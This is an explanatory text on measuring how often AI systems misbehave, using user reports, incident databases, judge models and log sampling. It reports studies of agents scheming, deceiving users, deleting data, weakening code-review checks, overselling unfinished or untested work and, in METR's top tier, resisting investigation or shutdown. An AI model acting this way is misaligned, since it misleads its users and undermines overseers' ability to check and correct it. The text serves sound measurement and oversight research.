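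Wang and colleagues built 108 offline versions of 96 incidents and ran five current models on them. In 51 versions, no model caused the reported harm. When they investigated why, they eventually reproduced the harm in 39 of the 51. Of these, 23 needed only an older or weaker model, and the other 16 needed changes to the test, such as more turns or a missing product detail. This suggests that many failed reproductions come from testing the wrong model or an incomplete copy of the situation. But the researchers kept trying until something worked or they ran out of permitted changes, which made success more likely. A weak model's mistake also doesn't prove that the reported model made the same one.

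A failed reproduction is evidence that the behavior is uncommon in the tested setup, and it may mean the developer has since fixed it. It isn't evidence that the user lied, unless the report says the behavior happens nearly every time. A successful reproduction makes a report more believable, but the original screenshot could still be fake even if the failure it shows really occurs.

### Hoaxes and duplicates

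Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity soon went viral. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that a researcher traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed on the site. A security flaw had also let people post as any agent. An investigator can catch the crudest fakes by looking for the original post.

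Li also tried to detect hidden human prompting from the timing of posts. The agents ran on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggested that a person had prompted the agent. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous and 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence. None of the six viral phenomena Li examined began with a clearly autonomous account. The percentages are rough because an agent's posts could also be irregular if its computer kept going offline.

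Duplicates are a more routine problem. Of the 895 credible posts in *Scheming in the wild*, 112 were about one incident in which an agent deleted someone's emails. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used software to group posts with similar wording and merge groups that described the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. They then reviewed each group of three or more posts.

The review shows how easy it is to merge separate incidents or count one incident more than once. It correctly separated six unrelated data deletions by one product that the software had merged into a single incident. But it also split five posts about another product into five incidents, although the paper's descriptions indicate that two of those posts concerned the same database deletion and two others the same erased codebase. The database deletion appears to be one that Wang and colleagues date to July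 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such errors barely affect a total of 698, but a study of trends should date incidents by when they happened, not when someone posted about them.

For their registry of agent incidents, Kumar and colleagues reduced 602 candidates to 487 records and published every merge decision so that others could check it. They listed 52 leads without a retrievable source separately and excluded them from all their statistics.

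### Writing the case definition

A case definition is a written rule that lets different people decide in the same way whether something counts. For the email assistant, it could say:

- **Include** a conversation if the user asked the assistant to send an email, the assistant stated that it had done so, and no message left the user's account within ten minutes.
- **Exclude** role-play, the company's own tests, and messages that left the account but bounced.
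- **Severity** is level 1 if the assistant corrects itself in the same conversation, level 2 if it doesn't, and level 3 if there is evidence of a resulting loss, such as a missed deadline.

The definition doesn't use the word "lied". Coders can check a mail log, but they can't check an intention. They also need worked examples of borderline cases:

| Borderline case | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
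| The assistant says "Your email is on its way", and the message leaves an hour later | Yes | The user would reasonably believe that it had gone, and ten minutes had passed |
| The assistant sends the message to the wrong person | No | This is a serious failure, but a message did leave, so it needs its own definition |
| The user asks for two emails, and the assistant sends one but says it sent both | Yes, once | The unit is the conversation, not the email |

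Investigators should define the behavior before they count cases. Otherwise a critic can stretch the definition to keep a dramatic case, or a company can narrow it to exclude an embarrassing one. Investigators can draft the definition on a small pilot batch and then apply it to new material. If they later find a gap, they should revise the definition, publish the change, and recode everything.

Some doubtful cases will remain, and investigators can count them both ways. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records in which it was debatable whether the AI agent itself had acted. Under their coding, 33% of the records of agent action involved real harm. That figure could range from 27% to 42%, depending on how the doubtful records were resolved.

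Severity levels are easier to apply when they refer to something more concrete than how alarming a case seems. For example, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, catalogs 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It grades each case separately for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Both scales have four tiers based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the behavior. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task, and the highest covers those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A language model then ranks the cases within each tier.

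Separate scales let METR report more than a single average. The agent both overreached and deceived in 25 of the cases, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer review. It never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

METR makes clear that the grading is more careful than the sampling. It chose 18 of the cases because they seemed interesting, from more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models. That number reflects how much Anthropic discloses and is weak evidence of whether its models behave worse than others. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld more severe incidents.

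### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should apply the definition to the same sample without seeing each other's answers. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so that person's judgments weren't independent and the team published no agreement figure.

The percentage of matching answers can be misleading when a behavior is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 conversations and each finds ten cases, but only five are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, so they agree 90% of the time. Yet if each had picked ten conversations at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

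κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of cases and would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A figure that low usually means the definition is vague. The coders should discuss the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the rule and test it on a fresh sample.

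*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of incidents involving children, measured agreement between coders on 150 randomly chosen cases before they discussed their differences. Their agreement on why the AI had failed was below 0.80 on a related measure, so the study treats all findings based on those labels as provisional.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

*Scheming in the wild* applied most of these steps on a large scale. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts and was told to keep anything doubtful. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the rest from 0 to 9 and was told to choose the lower score when in doubt.

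| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | – |
| Reports that passed the first screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports, scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

The rubric excludes ordinary errors, refusals the developer intended, complaints about political bias, deliberate misuse, conversations about AI consciousness, jokes and advertising. A post without a transcript should score 0, though the paper's examples include one that the researchers found convincing without a transcript.

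Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The total depends heavily on the threshold, since requiring a 6 would leave 182 incidents and requiring a 7 would leave 30. A score of 5 can mean partial evidence, minor behavior or doubts about credibility, so a well-documented minor incident and a serious accusation with weak evidence could both score 5. Separate scales like METR's would distinguish them. The incidents are also "scheming-related", meaning that many involve either acting against the user's wishes or concealment, but not the combination that defines scheming.

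Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. The model agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77. The model doesn't necessarily judge better than either expert, because the consensus was usually an average of their two scores, which contains less random error than one person's score. The researchers also chose this model as the best of nine on the same 52 posts, which inflates the 0.77 slightly.

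More importantly, the 52 posts were selected to include both clear examples and irrelevant material. Anyone who can tell the two apart will do fairly well on such a test. The total of 698 depends on distinguishing a 4 from a 5, and the weighted kappa gives little information about that. A random sample of posts scoring from 3 to 6 would have been more useful.

### Did incidents rise fivefold?

The study found 65 incidents in the first month, from October 12 to November 12, 2025, and 319 in the last, from February 9 to March 12, 2026, a 4.9-fold increase. The daily counts rose too consistently for chance to be a likely cause.

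Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two baselines. Reports that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 to 53,000 a month, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. There would have been about 111 incidents in the last month if they had only kept pace with the reports, and about 82 if they had only kept pace with negative posts. So the increase isn't just a result of more people complaining about AI on X or the search collecting more posts.

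The most important alternative explanation is that people used agents more, and the baselines don't measure that use. Several popular coding models and OpenClaw, a free framework for running personal agents, came out during those five months. If the people who post on X gave agents five times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, the failure rate per task didn't rise. The study didn't count those tasks, and its authors say they can't reliably track changes in the models' tendency to scheme.

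Better reporting could also explain part of the rise. The share of screened reports that qualified as incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. This would happen if agents misbehaved more often, but also if users learned to post full transcripts instead of complaints. The matplotlib episode happened in the final month and may have encouraged people to share similar stories. Agents also could have become more capable and gained wider permissions, making the same kinds of mistake serious enough to post about.

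Later figures make a steady worsening less likely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose researchers wrote the study, now runs the project as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded just over 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. June's total was therefore about half the 319 recorded in the month to March 12. Agent use probably didn't halve between March and June, and the models probably didn't become twice as reliable and then get worse again within weeks. Unless the observatory changed its methods, the monthly count must depend a good deal on what people happen to notice and post.

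## What reports alone can say about frequency

Journalists, academics and most regulators can read what users post about an AI product, but they can't see its logs. They can use authentic screenshots and a published number of conversations to calculate a minimum failure rate for the email assistant, but not a maximum. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own collection of scheming reports, and say that only the developers' internal monitoring data could show how far the true rate exceeds the minimum.

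Outsiders can estimate the missing numbers from public sources such as surveys and company statements. Or they can leave the overall rate unknown and ask whether a disproportionate share of the reports comes from one group of users.

### A question with a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues first put the question in a fixed form: among S that O, how many R per T? S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the harmful event and T the period. For the email assistant, the question could be "Among conversations in which a user asks the assistant to send an email, how many per week contain a false claim that it was sent?" S and O define the denominator, which the researchers call exposure. Writing out all four parts makes it harder to mismatch the counts, for example by dividing worldwide failures by the number of American users.

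The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash reports that manufacturers must file
2. a calculation that combines partial sources, such as a survey and a company's user figures
3. a plausible range from experts
4. abstention, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree

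Dividing estimated harm by estimated exposure gives the rate, so the result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. The analyst then classifies the trend by whether exposure and the rate rose or fell. The trend is "escalating" if both rose, "mitigating" if exposure rose but the rate fell, "concentrating" if exposure fell but the rate rose, and "receding" if both fell.

Trends can be easier to estimate than levels. If users report one failure in a thousand in each of two years, a doubling of reports means a doubling of failures, even if nobody knows what share of failures gets reported. But this only works if the share stays the same, and a viral story can change it.

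### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

The paper's main example is Americans who seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Chatbots responded harmfully in an estimated 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The rate of harmful responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, although their number grew by two thirds.

Nobody had published these totals, so Mengesha and colleagues built them from four sets of assumptions:

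- **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, with steady growth in between.
- **Country and market share.** About 18% of those users were in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of chatbot use matched its share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gives 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
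- **Relevant conversations.** Each week, 0.15% of users had one.
- **Undesired responses.** Chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

An average of 51 million weekly users in 2024 gives 51 million × 0.0015 × 52, or about 4 million conversations, and 60% of that is 2.4 million. In 2025 the average was about 154 million users, which gives 12 million conversations. More than half of those conversations took place after July, when the assumed rate of bad responses was much lower.

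The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It is the estimated share of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. This category is narrower than seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the share may not hold for other chatbots or for early 2024. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. For example, if the true share were 0.10% and OpenAI's system caught every case but wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users, the estimate would be 0.15%.

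An error in the 0.15% would change the totals but hardly affect the fall in the rate, because the same percentage is used to calculate both harm and exposure and cancels out. The 0.56 depends almost entirely on the rates of undesired responses, which are the weakest part of the calculation. They come from tests for which OpenAI deliberately chose conversations likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI says these rates are "not representative of average production traffic", but Mengesha and colleagues applied them to all relevant conversations. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations are therefore probably too high.

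There is better evidence that the rate fell. OpenAI estimates that its newer safeguards and model cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards by 65% in actual use. When clinicians graded answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an earlier one. That 52% reduction is much smaller than a drop from 60% to 8%, which is an 87% reduction. If the October model cut the rate by only 52% and the August model didn't cut it at all, the 2025 rate would be about 0.8 times the 2024 rate, and the number of harmful conversations would have more than doubled.

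All these measurements come from OpenAI and are about its own product. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with personalities and is popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users over the same period. Its responses could have become worse while the average across all chatbots improved.

Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how uncertain the classification was. They assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, drew random values within roughly those limits, and classified each draw. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable".

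The 58.6% is the share of simulation draws in which the rate fell while use grew, reduced by a penalty for disagreement about direction. With the rounded estimates, the rate falls while use grows in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14%, and barely changes in the rest. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, divides the remainder between the two categories in their original proportions, and labels everything else unclassifiable. The penalty is a cautious choice, but the factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgments. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out, so in that respect the simulation exaggerates the uncertainty.

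### When to abstain

The same method gave a clear answer for self-driving vehicles, but none for three other problems.

| Question, for the United States unless stated | Evidence on harm | Evidence on exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicle crashes | 537 reported in 2024, 1,021 in 2025 | About 57 million miles, then 187 million | Mitigating: from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles |
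| Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error | A few documented cases a year | No count of searches by state and local police | Unclassifiable |
| AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms worldwide | Recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50, but rose about 40% across the whole sector | Number of attacks unknown | Unclassifiable |
| Investment scams using deepfakes | Complaints of investment fraud rose from 48,000 to 73,000, with an unknown share involving deepfakes | Number of attempts unknown | Unclassifiable |

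In the vehicle case, a crash rate can be estimated because companies must report crashes and the industry publishes mileage. Even so, the researchers had to extrapolate the 2025 mileage, partly from Waymo's announcements and a guess at its share of the market. Rates are harder to estimate for scams and cyberattacks because attackers don't disclose their failed attempts. In the facial recognition case, the documented arrests are the ones that reached a court or a newspaper, and a change in their number could reflect more searches, worse errors or more persistent lawyers.

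Estimates of total victims based on complaints depend heavily on the share of victims assumed to complain. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. If the share were 5% for cryptocurrency investment fraud, the 62,000 complaints in 2025 would represent about 1.24 million victims. The total would be 3.1 million if the share were 2%, and 620,000 if it were 10%.

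For a new kind of AI failure, there may be no survey. In the email example, plausible guesses at the share of affected users who post a screenshot differ by a factor of 100, which is the point at which one should decline to estimate a rate. An outsider should either report the 50 confirmed cases without a rate or survey a random sample of users, including those who never complained.

### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

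Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, ask the narrower question of whether one group of users suffers failures more often than average. Answering it doesn't require the total number of failures, but the analyst does need reports about one particular system, the group each reporter belongs to, and each group's share of all users.

Suppose that customers of one mail provider make up 20% of the email assistant's users but file 35% of the reports. Their share of reports is 1.75 times their share of users. They might have more failures per user, or they might file more reports per failure. By Bayes' rule,

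share of reports / share of users = P(report | group) / P(report).

The probability of a report is the probability of a failure multiplied by the number of reports per failure. The right-hand side is therefore the group's relative risk, meaning its failure rate divided by the average, multiplied by its relative reporting, meaning its reports per failure divided by the average. Rearranging gives

relative risk = (share of reports / share of users) / relative reporting.

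If a group has at least β times its expected share of reports, and no group files more than b times the average number of reports per failure, the group's risk is at least β/b times the average. In an example from Dai and colleagues, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group's risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The average includes the group itself, so the gap with everyone else is larger. If the group makes up 20% of users and has 1.4 times the average risk, the others have (1 − 0.2 × 1.4)/0.8 = 0.9 times the average, and the group's risk is about 1.56 times theirs.

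The analyst also has to rule out chance. Reports arrive one at a time, and repeating an ordinary significance test after each one would eventually produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which allow continuous checking. One such test works like a series of bets. To test whether the mail provider's customers file more than 1.5 times their 20% share of reports, the analyst bets against the hypothesis that their true share is 30% or less. With a moderate bet, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.35, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the true share is exactly 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1, so the stake isn't expected to grow.

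Under that hypothesis, a stake that starts at 1 has at most a one in ten chance of reaching 10, however long the analyst keeps looking. Testing 29 groups at once raises the threshold to 290, which keeps the chance of wrongly flagging any group at one in ten. The real method also adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports in the order they arrived in 2021 and looked for age and sex groups with more than twice their expected share. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, and males aged 12 to 17 after 241, on May 8. With a threshold of three times the expected share, it flagged the same groups after 80 and 302 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected. The researchers already knew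 to look at myocarditis, but their result shows that a few dozen reports can be enough to detect a large excess.

They also used mortgage data from 2019, covering 183,000 applicants to three large lenders. The harm in question was a loan refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No actual complaints were available, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. These are the results of the betting test when it looked for groups with more than 1.2 times their expected share of reports, averaged over 100 random orderings:

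| Refused applicants most likely to report | Highest relative reporting in any group | Reports before the first flag | True relative risk of the first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with healthy debt ratios | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 |
| All equally | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 |
| Those with the worst debt ratios | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 |

The flagged groups did have a higher risk, even when some groups over-reported heavily. But the formula couldn't have guaranteed this, since 1.2/2.7 is only 0.44. A faster test that relies on a large-sample approximation did much worse in one setting, where it was set to flag groups with 1.6 times their expected share and applicants with the worst debt ratios reported most. It raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

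Stricter thresholds need far more data. With the threshold set at 1.8 times the expected share, the betting test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports, depending on who reported. A relative risk of 1.7 doesn't establish discrimination, because applicants with healthy debt ratios may have had other weaknesses.

### When a story goes viral in one group

Suppose a story about unsent emails spreads on a forum for the mail provider's customers. They start checking their sent mail, and their reports per failure rise to twice the average. If they still file 1.75 times their expected share of reports, the lower bound on their relative risk is 1.75/2 = 0.875. They could therefore have 12.5% fewer failures than average, although they earlier seemed to have at least 40% more.

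Publicity can also create the whole excess. If everyone has the same failure rate, the provider's customers should file 20% of the reports. If the story makes them 2.67 times as likely as other users to report a failure, they will file 40%, twice their expected share. An analyst who still assumed that relative reporting was at most 1.25 would conclude that their risk was at least 1.6 times the average, when it was average. More reports wouldn't correct the mistake, because a sequential test can only establish that the group is over-represented among the reports.

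Twofold over-reporting isn't an extreme assumption. French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after warnings in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. In 2017 a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox reached French patients amid heavy media coverage. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, or 42% of all those collected in France. The paper cites a study that found no pharmacological explanation.

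Publicity can affect a single brand in the same way. US complaints about speed control in Toyotas jumped in February 2010, after two major recalls. Consumer Reports (2011) found that complaints fell by about 96% over the following year, relative to the number of cars sold, and suggested that media coverage might have caused the peak. The recall repairs could explain part of the fall, but comparing Toyota's share of complaints with its share of cars would have given very different answers in February 2010 and a year later.

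An outsider can look at failures reported before the story spread, or check whether the group's share of complaints about unrelated problems rose at the same time. It also helps to state how much over-reporting would account for the whole result. If a group has 1.75 times its expected share of reports, the excess disappears if the group files 1.75 times the average number of reports per failure. If a group had seven times its expected share and filed at most double the average number of reports per failure, its risk would still be at least 3.5 times the average.

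### What incident databases count and miss

Dai and colleagues exclude news-based catalogs of AI incidents from their method. A catalog that covers hundreds of systems has no single population of users to compare with, and journalists and editors have already chosen which cases to include.

The two best-known catalogs collect incidents differently. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit articles. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they happen to come across. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. It processes news in four-day windows, so a follow-up article a week later can become a second incident.

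Neither catalog counts consistent units. When the researchers searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The 12 matches in the AI Incident Database included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three broader stories, one of them about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Largely because of two of the broader stories, the software estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound on harm, but a count is only safe to use that way after someone has removed the tests, duplicates and general articles.

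The catalogs also over-represent prominent companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that media-based databases skew toward large, English-speaking AI developers and deployers. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any publicly listed company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. That count can't show that OpenAI's products fail more often, because they have far more users and attract more press than most.

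Rankings of harms also depend on what gets reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* counted 316 incidents involving the sexualization of children and 79 involving addiction or compulsive use. According to the study, this ranking reflects what reaches public reports and doesn't show that sexualization is the greater harm. The study took 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from the OECD monitor, so that monitor's choice of news strongly influenced the result.

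Collecting complaints directly from users bypasses journalists but doesn't supply a denominator. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analyzed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and found that each had a distinctive mix of complaints, with privacy more prominent for Google's Gemini. A larger share of privacy complaints doesn't mean that Gemini's users have more privacy problems. If one chatbot has 10 privacy complaints out of 50 and another has 40 out of 400, privacy makes up 20% of complaints about the first and 10% about the second. But if both had the same number of users, equally ready to complain, the second would have four times as many privacy problems per user.

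## Measuring a rate from usage records

A developer can sample its own logs, and an auditor can do the same if the developer allows it. Academics can use transcripts that users have donated. All of them can estimate a rate without guessing how many affected users post a screenshot. But there are far too many records for people to read, so investigators usually rely on a judge model, a language model that labels transcripts according to a written rubric.

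### Overselling and monitor evasion by coding agents

In August 2026 the research lab Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers about 8,600 real coding sessions and measures two behaviors. An agent oversells if its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than it is. An agent evades monitoring if it weakens a check on its own work, such as a required code review, without the user's permission.

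More than half of the sessions came from a public dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. Open-source developers contribute to it by installing a tool that logs their sessions with coding agents. The rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

Transluce refined its rubrics in several rounds. Anthropic's Claude Fable drafted each rubric from a description of the behavior and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers edited the drafts. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had labeled severe, and revised the wording. Then, for every severe case, a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the best argument that the behavior had not occurred and decided whether to overturn the label. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

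The judge, Claude Opus 5, recorded whether the behavior was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe, meaning the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one severe case of overselling, an agent had to interview a user about a project, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 blank answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them as firm decisions. In a minor case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page.

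| Source of sessions | Behavior | Sessions judged | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The study's conclusion applies the severe rates of 1.9% and 1.8% to all 8,600 transcripts, but those rates are for SWE-chat alone. With both sources combined, the severe rate is about 1.1% for each behavior. The combined rate isn't a better estimate for coding agents in general, because it depends on how many sessions each source happened to supply.

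The severity threshold affects the measured rate even more. Agents oversell in a third of SWE-chat sessions if minor cases count, but in only one of every 55 if they don't.

Transluce warns against using its data to compare models, because developers use different models for different tasks. It also found that omissions were hard to detect, and that a transcript without the full codebase often didn't show how much a skipped test mattered. Under the rubrics, the judge could call a case severe only with strong evidence, which probably makes the severe rates too low. But some users seemed content for the agent to skip a check, and a few of those cases may not belong in the count.

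### Choosing the unit

A severe rate of 1.9% in 4,990 sessions means about 95 sessions. Across the SWE-chat dataset, which has grown to almost 18,000 sessions, the average session has about 13 user prompts and 111 tool calls, which are actions such as editing a file or running a command. If Transluce's sample was typical and each of the 95 sessions contained one severe case, the same data give three rates:

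| Unit | Rate of severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|
| Session | 1 in 53 |
| User prompt | 1 in 670 |
| Tool call | 1 in 5,800 |

The rate per session is the most useful for someone deciding whether to check an agent's work at the end of each session. But it rises as sessions get longer, even if the agent's behavior stays the same. If each prompt has a 1 in 670 chance of leading to a severe case, the chance of at least one is 1.9% in a session with 13 prompts and 3.8% in one with 26. A rate per prompt or tool call avoids this problem.

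Many sessions had no monitoring or review, so they couldn't have contained monitor evasion. Transluce doesn't say how many. If a third of the sessions had a check, the severe rate among those would be 5.7%. The rate among sessions with a check is better for judging how an agent behaves when it faces one, while the rate across all sessions is better for estimating the total number of cases. Transluce may also have found almost no evasion in its own sessions because few of them had a check to evade.

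Almost half of the severe evasion cases, 41 in all, came from one developer's sessions. Transluce suggests that this developer's detailed review rules gave the agents more to break. Without those sessions, the rate would still be about 1.1% or higher. The study's breakdown by user lists 21 developers with at least one severe case, which would be 7% of developers if the sample included 300. An investigator should publish the number of affected users alongside the session rate to show whether the problem is widespread or concentrated.

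A rate for hiring software can be calculated per decision or per applicant. A person who sends 100 applications, as Derek Mobley did, counts 100 times in the first and once in the second. Companies also choose different units. OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal planning is a share of weekly users, so it can't be directly compared with another company's rate per conversation.

### Random samples and oversampling

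In a simple random sample, every unit has the same chance of selection. If the units are messages, a conversation with 50 messages is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one. Sampling messages works for a rate per message but would distort a rate per conversation.

Random samples are inefficient for rare behaviors. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a behavior needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing even once in a sample of 100,000 conversations. OpenAI therefore considers targeted tests better for rare but severe risks.

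An investigator can also oversample the riskiest uses and then correct for having done so. Suppose the email assistant handles ten million email requests a week, and the connection to the mail server returns an error in 2% of them. The investigator reads 1,000 requests with an error and 1,000 without one:

| Type of request | Requests per week | False reports in 1,000 | Estimated false reports per week |
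|---|---|---|---|
| Connection error | 200,000 | 200 | 40,000 |
| No error | 9,800,000 | 1 | 9,800 |

The investigator found false reports in 201 of 2,000 sampled requests, or 10%, but that isn't the assistant's failure rate, because half the sample came from a group that makes up 2% of requests. Weighting each group by its true size gives an estimated 49,800 false reports, or 0.5% of all requests. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have contained only about ten false reports, too few to learn much about the causes. However, the weighted estimate depends heavily on one false report, from a request without an error, which accounts for 9,800 of the 49,800. A second such report would have raised the estimate to 59,600.

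Oversampling helps most when the risky group contains a large share of the failures. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Sheahan found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's rules for its models. If 10% of conversations were like this, they would contain only about 18% of the violations. They would be a good place to look for new kinds of failure, but an investigator who read only these would miss most of the violations.

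### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge model's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless records that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate includes real cases and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

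true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.1% of a million sessions, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 real cases and 9,990 (1%) of the other 999,000 sessions. The observed rate is therefore about 1.1%, or about eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged sessions are real cases. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

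For a behavior this rare, the correction requires a very precise figure for specificity. With the same observed rate, a specificity of 99.1% would give an estimate of 0.21%, and a specificity of 98.9% would give an estimate below zero. Even if people labeled 10,000 harmless sessions to measure specificity, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points.

It is usually easier to have people check a random sample of the flagged sessions. If the judge flagged 1.089% of all sessions and 8.3% of those are real cases, it found real cases in 0.09% of all sessions. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 90% gives a rate of 0.1%.

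Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the 100 missed cases are hidden among 989,000 unflagged sessions. To estimate it, the investigator can run the judge on the confirmed conversations behind the fifty viral screenshots and count how many it flags, although these failures may be more obvious than typical ones.

A test set with many bad examples can make a judge's flags look more reliable than they are. If half the sessions in a test set were real cases, 99% of the flags from the judge in this example would be correct, compared with 8% in ordinary use. Sheahan deliberately evaluated judges on a set with a higher proportion of problem cases than real traffic. That is a sensible way to compare judges, but the share of correct flags won't carry over to production.

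Transluce didn't publish its judge's sensitivity or specificity. If they were 90% and 99%, correcting for the judge's errors would lower the 1.9% rate of severe evasion to 1.0%. The judge's specificity was probably higher than 99%, because it flagged at most one of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions for severe evasion. But a judge has more chances to raise a false alarm in sessions with elaborate review rules, and those seem to have been more common in SWE-chat. The skeptical second model examined only cases that the judge had called severe, so it could reduce false alarms but not find missed cases.

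### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

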